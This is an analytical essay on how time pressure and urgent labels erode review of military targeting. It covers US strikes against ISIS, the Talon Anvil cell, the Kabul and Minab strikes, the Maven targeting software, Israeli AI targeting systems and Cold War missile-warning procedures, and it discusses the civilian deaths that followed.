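### Why the urgent label spreads

At 90% utilisation, a routine case waits ten times as long as an urgent one, whatever the share of urgent cases. Marking a case urgent shortens its wait by about 4.5 hours when a tenth of cases are marked urgent, and by 14.5 hours when four fifths are. Officers who nominate targets therefore have more reason to mark their own cases urgent as their colleagues do so more often. This can happen without dishonesty, since most cases seem urgent to the person who submitted them.

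The urgent label stops working as more cases receive it. Once 80% of cases are marked urgent, those cases wait 1.6 hours on average, which is too long for a target likely to drive away within the hour. Officers who need a quick answer can no longer get one by moving up the queue, so they have a reason to ask for a shorter review.

Shortening the review of urgent cases greatly reduces waiting times. If 80% of cases are still urgent and the reviewer spends 15 minutes instead of 30 on each of them, the urgent wait falls from 1.6 hours to 17 minutes. The routine wait falls from 16 hours to 37 minutes, even though routine cases still get a full review. These improvements appear in the statistics within days. But on Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, with κ at 2, the share of catchable errors that the reviewer misses in an urgent case rises from 37% to 61%, and this increase appears in the statistics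 only if somebody later finds the errors.

An organisation can also weaken a check without asking anyone to read faster, by leaving out a second approver or a lawyer, or by accepting less certainty. The American air war against Islamic State (ISIS) involved all three.

### Planned and dynamic strikes

Khan (2021) describes how US forces approved strikes in that war, drawing on more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties for a *New York Times* investigation. For a planned strike, which the military calls "deliberate", analysts first had to identify the target. The officer with authority to approve the strike needed "reasonable certainty" that the target served some function for the enemy. Analysts then studied who used the place and when, often from weeks or months of video. A computer estimated how many civilians the strike would kill, based on the weapon,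 building type and population density.

The next step was to take precautions, such as using a smaller weapon or attacking when fewer people were about. The officer weighed the expected deaths against the military advantage, and discarded the target if they exceeded a limit called the noncombatant cutoff value. A legal review was the last official step, but a pilot could still call off the attack if a civilian walked into view.

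Dynamic targeting means striking targets that were identified too late, or not selected in time, for this planned process. Remote operations centers called strike cells handled these targets within minutes or hours. The cells had to answer the same questions about identity and proportionality, but could answer them much more briefly. If friendly forces were under threat, a cell was more likely to rely on an on-the-spot reading of a video feed than on a full estimate of civilian deaths. According to Khan, the overwhelming majority of the campaign's strikes were dynamic, and the share of planned strikes shrank over time.

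A strike in East Mosul on 13 January 2017 gives an idea of the pace. Iraqi troops were 120 metres from the neighbourhood. In a text chat, an American ground controller and aircrew noted a man with a rifle on a rooftop, who then fired, and another man running in and out of a building. They typed in a count of the men, women and children they could see, then the coordinates, and the controller cleared the attack. The building was an abandoned school, and ISIS had ordered three families into it. Someone in the chat remarked that there seemed to be children in the area, but only near the end of a series of strikes. The military blacked out the count before releasing the record, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had seen the families before the attack.

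Khan also found that a bomb aimed at one car in Mosul in 2016 hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the approving official was saving more precise weapons for other imminent strikes. This resembles the congestion that Alizamir and colleagues model, except that the scarce resource was precise weapons rather than the reviewer's time.

These procedures were used in the war against ISIS, and current ones may differ. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version, and that the latest public edition dates from 2018.

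### Self-defence and Talon Anvil

Strikes in self-defence did not need the officer's approval that even dynamic strikes normally required. In Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, Dave Philipps, one of the *Times* reporters who investigated the air war, explained that troops who are about to die, or whose allies are, may fire without the required period of observation, the approving commander's decision or the lawyer's advice. The rule exists because soldiers under attack cannot wait for a queue to clear.

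Talon Anvil was a secret cell of about 20 people, mostly from the Army's Delta Force, that picked targets from video screens around the clock. According to Philipps, the commander with approval authority too often told the cell to wait or refused its requests, so it began to classify the "vast majority" of its strikes as self-defence, including strikes far behind the front line. In practice, authority to approve strikes passed from a commander with a lawyer beside him to senior enlisted soldiers who had trained for raids. They typically served about three months at a time, and people who worked with the cell noticed that bad strikes sometimes clustered when a new team arrived.

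Philipps estimates that the cell launched 80% or 90% of all strikes, but says secrecy rules out an exact figure. Khan more cautiously attributes "a significant portion" of the air war in Syria to it. Both estimates cover all of the cell's strikes, not just those it classified as self-defence, for which Philipps gives no percentage.

Other people still had some ability to stop a strike. Some pilots refused to drop weapons, and intelligence analysts in the United States called the cell to argue. But the cell was in charge, so analysts who saw a mistake coming could not prevent it.

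Philipps describes one morning in March 2017, a week before allied troops were due to enter the area around Karama, a Syrian farming village. The cell told its drone crews that it wanted to use up all their bombs and missiles that day. It had intelligence that one building was an ISIS command centre, but the crews saw no movement, picked up no enemy radios or phones, and wanted to watch for a few hours. The cell ordered them to drop a 500-pound bomb at once, and women and children came out of the wreckage. The crews counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured and reported it immediately.

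Central Command, which runs US operations in Syria, told the reporters that no such event had happened. The military said throughout the war that its procedures were careful. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, told Khan that it works "diligently" to avoid harming civilians and investigates every credible report, but that mistakes happen and people facing a credible threat often lack time.

Much of the case against the cell rests on officials who spoke to the *Times*, four of whom had dealt with it directly. The records that might settle the matter are classified. The law professor Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, also concludes that some units relied too heavily on self-defence and so bypassed rules that senior commanders had imposed, but his main source is Khan's article, so he adds little independent support. Margulies reports that an official review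 of one strike the cell ordered, at Baghuz in Syria in March 2019, acknowledged flaws in the information that those who chose the target had at the time, and a need for more training in protecting civilians.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and almost 200 Afghans. US forces were expecting another attack and fired in self-defence against what they took to be an imminent threat. The rules reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians, whereas many other strikes outside battlefields required "near certainty".

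Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former US official, summarises and criticises the official review by Air Force Lieutenant General Sami Said. The targeting team had about eight hours. It was looking for a white Toyota Corolla, the most common kind of car in Afghanistan, and Ahmadi drove one. The team connected a laptop bag his employer handed him with intelligence about the airport bombing, and thought the large bottles he filled with water for his home were explosives.

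Said found confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also concluded that the short timetable had made it hard to do the careful analysis that would have exposed the error, though the head of Central Command had earlier denied that the strike was rushed. Said found no negligence, but he recommended better information sharing and a "red team" whose job is to argue against the choice of target.

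More time would not necessarily have helped. In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer who starts out too close to approval becomes more accurate if she gathers more evidence. A reviewer who misreads innocent facts as signs of guilt may not, because her running total of evidence drifts towards the wrong answer. If it does so at half the usual speed, so that A is −0.25, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 makes her gather more evidence but increases her error rate from 62% to 73%. Extra hours would have been useful if somebody had used them to investigate a different kind of question, such as what the buildings Ahmadi visited were. The team did not know that one was the office of the American aid group that employed him.

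Time pressure better explains what happened in the last minutes. Children were visible on the video two minutes before launch, though Said thought they were easy to miss. CIA analysts in another location apparently also had indications of children, but their information did not reach the operators in time. Poor organisation was still partly at fault, since the team could have assigned someone to look for children from the start. The review also blamed a lack of high-resolution video, according to Margulies.

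The military had known about the underlying problem for years. CIVIC (2022), which campaigns to protect civilians in war, cites a 2013 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that found misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, particularly when troops believed somebody had hostile intent. Soldiers have to judge hostile intent before firing in self-defence, so the self-defence rule removes other people's checks from the decision that most needs them.

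### Comparing urgent strikes with planned ones

Larry Lewis, whom the Department of Defense hired to study civilian casualties, found in a 2018 review that the civilian casualty rate had risen every year that Talon Anvil operated in Syria. According to Philipps, it had reached about ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Khan describes Lewis's analysis for the review as "quashed", so outsiders cannot easily check how similar the operations were.

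The comparison is between two countries and does not separate strikes labelled self-defence from others. Urgent strikes also tend to happen where civilians are in most danger, such as in a town with troops fighting nearby. Suppose that 10% of strikes in towns and 1% of strikes in open country harm civilians, whichever procedure the military uses. If 80% of urgent strikes and 10% of planned ones are in towns, then 8.2% of urgent strikes and 1.9% of planned ones harm civilians. Urgent strikes would harm civilians more than four times as often, entirely because more of them are in towns.

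Conditions alone could produce a tenfold gap only if the worst were at least ten times as dangerous to civilians as the mildest. A crowded building and an empty road could differ that much. Such a difference would be more surprising between operations that an expert had chosen for their similarity, and Lewis himself could not explain the gap by the ordinary hazards of war. The yearly rise within Syria does not depend on comparing countries, but the fighting there also changed from year to year.

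The Karama strike is better evidence about the checks themselves. Nobody was under attack, the crews saw no sign of the enemy, and they asked for time to watch. A commander who insisted on the usual observation might well have prevented the deaths. A few cases like this show that skipping checks can kill people, but not how many of the war's civilian deaths resulted from skipped checks.

Full procedures would not have prevented all of the civilian deaths. Khan found that strikes planned well in advance frequently killed civilians. In more than half of the cases the military judged credible, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. A lawyer's review beforehand would not have stopped those deaths, though a wider camera view or another drone might have.

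Strict review also harms people, and its victims are harder to count. If a commander asks for another hour of video while a car bomb approaches a checkpoint, the soldiers there may die. Philipps acknowledges that Talon Anvil's campaign helped drive ISIS out of its territory. A slower campaign might have left more people under ISIS for longer. A fair comparison would weigh civilian deaths in hurried strikes against deaths caused by delay, counting only delays in real emergencies. Waiting an hour at Karama, a week before the ground attack, would have done very little harm.

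### What the military recorded

To make that comparison, researchers would need to know which procedure each strike followed, how long anyone had watched the target and what happened to the people there. Congress ordered an independent assessment of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. RAND's report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), is based on interviews with more than 80 people and an analysis of strike data, casualty assessments and investigations. The team finished the research in February 2021, before the Kabul strike and the *Times* articles on Talon Anvil. Lewis was on the team, so the study is not fully independent of his earlier work.

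McNerney and colleagues found that the military was strongly committed to the law of war and had a system that ensured it assessed each report of a civilian casualty. But the data behind those assessments could be incomplete, and forces could not always reconstruct the circumstances of an operation. Investigations varied widely in detail, and the people involved in an incident often never saw the results. The military also set a higher standard for accepting a report as credible than it publicly stated.

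Reports from journalists, aid groups and other outsiders accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Aerial video is a poor way to tell who was inside a collapsed building. Khan found that the military had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases in her documents, and that the command that approved a strike often examined it as well.

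Gaps like these can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose urgent and planned strikes both harm civilians 5% of the time, but the military detects 60% of those cases after planned strikes, where it has weeks of video, and only 30% after urgent ones. It will record harm in 3% of planned strikes and 1.5% of urgent ones, so the urgent procedure will look twice as safe. A low recorded rate after urgent strikes is therefore weak evidence that hurrying did no harm, unless somebody has looked equally hard for victims of both kinds of strike. Audits of expedited cases would have to meet the same condition.

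### Urgent approval of the weapons themselves

The Pentagon can also expedite its approval of a weapon. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), some autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the standard weapons review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the procedure in March 2026. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

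These steps may change soon, or may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. A new version could change the list of approvers or the terms of the waiver.

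A waiver of this kind skips the senior review rather than speeding it up, and its effects last longer than those of one hurried strike. If the review would have caught a fault that causes one wrongful attack in every 200, a waiver leaves that fault in every copy of the weapon. After 1,000 attacks, the fault will have caused about five wrongful ones. If the weapon is autonomous, there may be no later review of individual targets to prevent them. The weapon still goes through the standard weapons review.

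The directive does keep one safeguard that the self-defence rule lacked, because a military service that wants a weapon sooner has to convince the Deputy Secretary. Under the self-defence rule, Talon Anvil both wanted the strikes and decided which of them were urgent. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last.

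It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. In future, the notices to Congress should let at least the committee members tell which is the case.

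Pressure for speed is increasing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If the Pentagon approves weapons faster, monitoring them after deployment matters more, because it may be the first chance to find a fault that a fuller review would have caught.

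Some evidence suggests that this monitoring is weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from a small sample of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, which are separate from Directive 3000.09, had filled three of its ten posts.

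The senior review may also miss software that influences who dies. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the Pentagon would have to update its definition to include it. Without that change, a drone might need senior officials' approval twice, while the software that generates its targets would not need it at all.

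## AI-generated targets and the people who approve them

The best-known targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. American forces used it to help choose targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials say people still decide what to attack. But those people must review more proposals than analysts could prepare by hand, and they may know less about each target because they did less of the preparation.

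### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts. The first is a set of computer-vision algorithms, which contractors trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery to pick out objects in new footage. The second is the Maven Smart System, a single display built by Palantir that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text.

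Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The display shows a map with white dots, along with coordinates, elevation, what is at each place and whether it is friendly. AI also helps officers select targets and match them with weapons. By March 2026, the US military had more than 25,000 accounts on the system.

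A computer-vision algorithm typically draws a box around part of an image and gives it a label, such as "vehicle", and a score. Someone chooses a cut-off score, and only boxes that score above it appear on an analyst's screen. With a lower cut-off, analysts see more of the real vehicles but also have more mistakes to review.

The labels affect how much work is left for the analyst. In one early case, Manson says, Microsoft found finer categories too hard and settled for "people" and "vehicles". Some objects covered as few as three pixels. The law of war requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and the label "person" does not help with that. Experienced drone screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson stresses that the algorithms have improved since then, especially after 2022, when the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment.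 In one case, Ukrainian forces heard about what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later.

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. At the overall rates, the software would misidentify about 400 of 1,000 objects and analysts about 160. Reviewers would have to correct 240 of the software's mistakes to match analysts working alone. The software may still be worth using, because it can search far more footage than people can, and newer versions may be more accurate.

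After an object is identified, its nomination as a target should go through the kinds of checks that Khan described for planned strikes. At each check, a person has to decide something that the software's output leaves open.

| Step | What software can supply | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a location, a label and the stored intelligence | whether the label is right and still current |
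| Civilian harm | an estimate from weapon, building type and population density | who is actually in and around the building |
| Legal advice | a file on the target | whether the target is lawful and the expected harm proportionate |
| Approval | a ranking and a suggested weapon | whether to strike, wait or drop the target |

The later steps depend on identifying the target correctly. If an analyst mistakes a school for a barracks, the estimate of civilian deaths will be for the wrong kind of building. A lawyer who reads the file may then give advice that would be sound if the building were a barracks.

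### Targets processed, nominated and struck

People who quote figures about AI targeting often don't make clear what they are counting. A processed target may be any object the software examined. A nominated target is one somebody has proposed for attack, and a struck target is one forces have hit. If software examines 50,000 objects in a day, analysts nominate 1,000 of them and forces strike 400, somebody could give any of these numbers as the day's target count.

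The public figures for Iran are counts of struck targets. The United States announced 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 11,000 by 31 March, the 32nd day of the war. That is an average of about 320 a day after the first day. On 10 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a total of more than 13,000, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026).

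*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Manson cautions that AI was not the only reason for the pace of the first day. The pace of strikes also doesn't measure how fast anyone reviewed them, because a military can spend weeks preparing a target list and then attack everything on it in a day.

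In previous conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing proposed target lists and checking that each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in minutes, according to people familiar with a Pentagon review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites their account from Bloomberg.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If the first group worked 40-hour weeks and the one person worked 12 hours every day, the working time per target fell from at least 50 hours to about five minutes. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar's figures cover planning as a whole, so they don't show how much of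 those five minutes anyone spent checking that the target was right.

In another comparison, from chorrocks's essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, 20 intelligence analysts now do what once took 2,000. That earlier staff is at least 20 times as large as the earlier staff in Sankar's comparison, presumably because the two count different jobs. Neither comparison includes the number of mistakes the old and new teams made or caught.

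### Minutes of review per target

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes. If 1,000 target nominations arrive each day, the team can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If better software raises the number of nominations to 5,000, the time for each falls to 2.9 minutes. The team would need 100 reviewers to keep it at 14.4.

These averages overstate the time available for each review. If two people have to examine every nomination, each has half as long to do it. If the team spends only 80% of its available time on reviews, to avoid a long queue, the averages fall to 11.5 and 2.3 minutes.

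On Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, with κ at 2, reviewers miss about 62% of catchable errors in a 14.4-minute review and 91% in a 2.9-minute review. Suppose one nomination in 100 contains such an error. At 1,000 nominations a day, with 14.4 minutes for each, reviewers miss about six of the ten bad ones. At 5,000 a day, with 2.9 minutes for each, they miss about 45 of 50. A fivefold rise in nominations therefore lets through more than seven times as many bad ones.

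A team can spend more time on hard cases by spending less on easy ones. If 4,000 of the 5,000 nominations are clear, such as a tank in an empty desert, and need only a minute each, the team has 10.4 minutes for each of the other 1,000. But the team first has to recognise which cases are hard. A building that the database lists as a military compound may look like an easy case even if the listing is wrong.

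### The case for speed and the testimony against it

The military argues that people still make the decisions and that software leaves them more time to do so. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his personnel process vast amounts of information while humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Manson writes that Maven's early supporters hoped it would also make strikes more accurate and protect civilians. One of them pointed out that the United States regularly makes mistakes in war without Maven.

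Faster processing can give reviewers more time to judge each target. Suppose that the 20 reviewers handle 1,000 targets a day and have 14.4 minutes for each, but spend 12 of those minutes finding images and copying coordinates. That leaves 2.4 minutes to judge the target. If software cuts the preparation to one minute, they have 13.4 minutes.

That benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to attack more targets. At 5,000 a day, the reviewers would have only 1.9 minutes for judgement, less than they had without the software. In this example, they have more time than before only if the number of targets stays below about 4,200 a day. The military would therefore have to show both that it processes data faster and that reviewers spend more time on judgement than before.

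Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, doubts that people are keeping up with AI. He told the *Guardian* that it recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", as Fortune (2026) reports. The Brennan Center notes that military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, but that many claims about how well such technology works remain untested.

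On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over decisions that AI helps to make. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper and these witnesses could both be right. An officer may have full authority to reject a target and still approve it because he lacks the time and information to find what is wrong with it.

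### Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems

A similar dispute arose over Israeli targeting in Gaza. The magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the reporters that they sometimes spent only seconds checking a name Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that its systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently examine whether each target meets the legal requirements.

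Officers could meet a duty to examine every target with very short examinations, so the military's reply doesn't show how carefully they checked the names. The officers' claims are anonymous and may not describe every unit or every stage of the war. Records of how long each file was open and how often officers rejected a name would be better evidence than either statement.

### The school in Minab

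On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other reports put the toll above 170.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. By mid-October, officials were saying it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said it was still going on. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying *The Atlantic*, reported that the government had not stated the causes. As of that date, no published official finding had established any role for AI. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to submit its final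 report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the report complete.

A UN-backed mission has published its own finding of reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime because the attack was indiscriminate. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. Outsiders' knowledge of what went wrong inside the US military comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen anonymous current and former officials.

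The school's land had once been part of a military compound. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Some US intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

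*The New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the pitch that was there in 2018. The officials' images may have been older than reported or lacked detail, or nobody may have recognised what was in them.

Staff could still have caught the error while preparing the strikes, but officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left them less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to strike, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If so, they showed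 a form of automation bias in which people miss problems the machine does not flag.

According to the same Hindustan Times article, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The two accounts suggest that staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the new functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

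In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing unnamed sources, that people were at fault. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Both reports are compatible with Bloomberg's account. The wrong classification predated the operation by years, so Maven need not have created it. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven ranked the school as a priority. The officials claim that staff trusted the software to detect a mistake already in the records. If they are right, reliance on AI contributed to the failure to correct it.

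Writers disagree about how much that matters. Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, not the presence of AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI worsens existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers exercise judgement. Lawfare is right that removing Maven would have left the old classification in place, and an analyst working by hand might also have believed it. But an analyst who spent hours on a target list would have had more chances to look at a recent image than one who finished it in minutes.

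More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the main database. Suppose three people review each target, and each would catch an outdated record 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in fewer than one case in 100. But if all three consult only the same wrong entry, they will all miss it, however long they spend. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could send discrepancies to a person. This would help mainly because the information comes from outside the database.

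Semafor warns that automation could allow deadly errors on a large scale. If one record in 1,000 is as badly out of date as the one for Minab, a list of 100 targets will probably contain none, but a list of 13,000 will contain about 13.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more likely in general. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived at an airbase there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

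The first two rows of the table below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study. The third row is calculated by division.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike.

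Maven may have contributed to the additional strikes, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. But the increase had other causes too. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which reportedly removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. The number of strikes had already begun to rise in the spring of 2017, months before Maven arrived.

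The change in the rules seriously weakens the comparison. The looser rules applied for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven but for all 24 months after, so we would expect more harm in the second period even if Maven had no effect. A better comparison would start in April 2017, so that the looser rules applied throughout, although it would leave only a few months of strikes before Maven arrived.

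Chance may also explain part of the difference. Airwars recorded civilian deaths or injuries in about one strike in seven before Maven (roughly 9 of 64) and in more than one in five after (roughly 31 of 153). If the true risk per strike had not changed and strikes were independent, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

Outsiders also do not know how many of the later strikes involved Maven. If it contributed to 30% of them, and the others harmed civilians as often as before, a third of the strikes that used Maven would have to have harmed civilians for the overall rate to rise from one in seven to one in five. The same totals could arise if Maven had no effect and every strike became somewhat more dangerous to civilians. Shabibi himself says that because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, it is almost impossible to establish AI's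 role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. According to Airwars, the military first said publicly in February 2024, after attacks in Iraq and Syria, that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes.

The civilian death toll is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the whole US campaign there since 2007 has killed 91 to 167 civilians, whereas US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, so its totals can change when more people report deaths as well as when more people die. The looser rules may have affected the official figures too. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that the military may have counted more of the civilians it killed as combatants.

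The figures justify Shabibi's narrower claim that there is no evidence of a benefit. Deaths per strike rose, whereas they might have fallen if Maven had made each strike much safer. But Maven could have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more, and the totals would look the same. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, a claim these data neither confirm nor rule out.

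Maven's accuracy in those years gives some reason for concern. The Intercept, citing Manson's book, reports that its first algorithms correctly detected objects less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's developers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

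Outsiders know more about Maven's part in an attack near Barisha, Syria, during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. As Shabibi recounts from Manson's reporting, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two fellow labourers, both friends, had been on their way home. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The software had found a real vehicle, so checking the detection would not have protected the men unless somebody had also found out who was inside. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

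## Air defence and missile warning, where the deadline is fixed

A commander who doubts a target nomination can usually postpone the strike, but officers warned of incoming missiles have a deadline they cannot move. If nobody has resolved the warning by the time a response would have to start, they must either act on it or let it pass. American records from the Cold War show in some detail how the military reviewed such warnings and how often they proved false. Official inquiries into shootdowns by a warship in 1988 and by Patriot missile batteries in 2003 describe the same problem with even less time to decide.

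### The three levels of missile-warning conference

The American warning system combined infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, with ground radars, which track the missile. Four command posts evaluated the data: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers; the Pentagon's National Military Command Center; and an alternate centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes three levels of conference call between these posts.

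In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what their screens showed, and NORAD's commander judged whether North America might be under threat. If he thought so, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order protective steps. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president, though none had ever been convened.

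*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, describes the tests for moving up a level. NORAD staff first called the site of the sensor that had raised the alarm. If the site had detected nothing, they looked for a fault in their own equipment. If it had detected the same launch, the commander convened a threat assessment conference. He would report "high confidence" to the president once a second type of sensor, such as a radar after a satellite, had confirmed the launch.

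Waiting for that confirmation uses up time needed to act on it. In Marsh's timeline, a second type of sensor confirms a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happens, and an order to fire back takes at least three minutes to carry out. A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives after about 12 minutes, so the president has to decide by the ninth minute. After the conferences, he would have 2.5 minutes to decide if the confirmation came early and none if it came late. A missile from Soviet territory takes about half an hour to arrive, which would leave him 20.5 or 17.5 minutes.

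### The record from 1977 to 1983

Marsh reproduces NORAD's own counts. The first column below covers missile display conferences about possible threats and excludes the 1,000 to 4,000 routine ones NORAD held each year.

| Year | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
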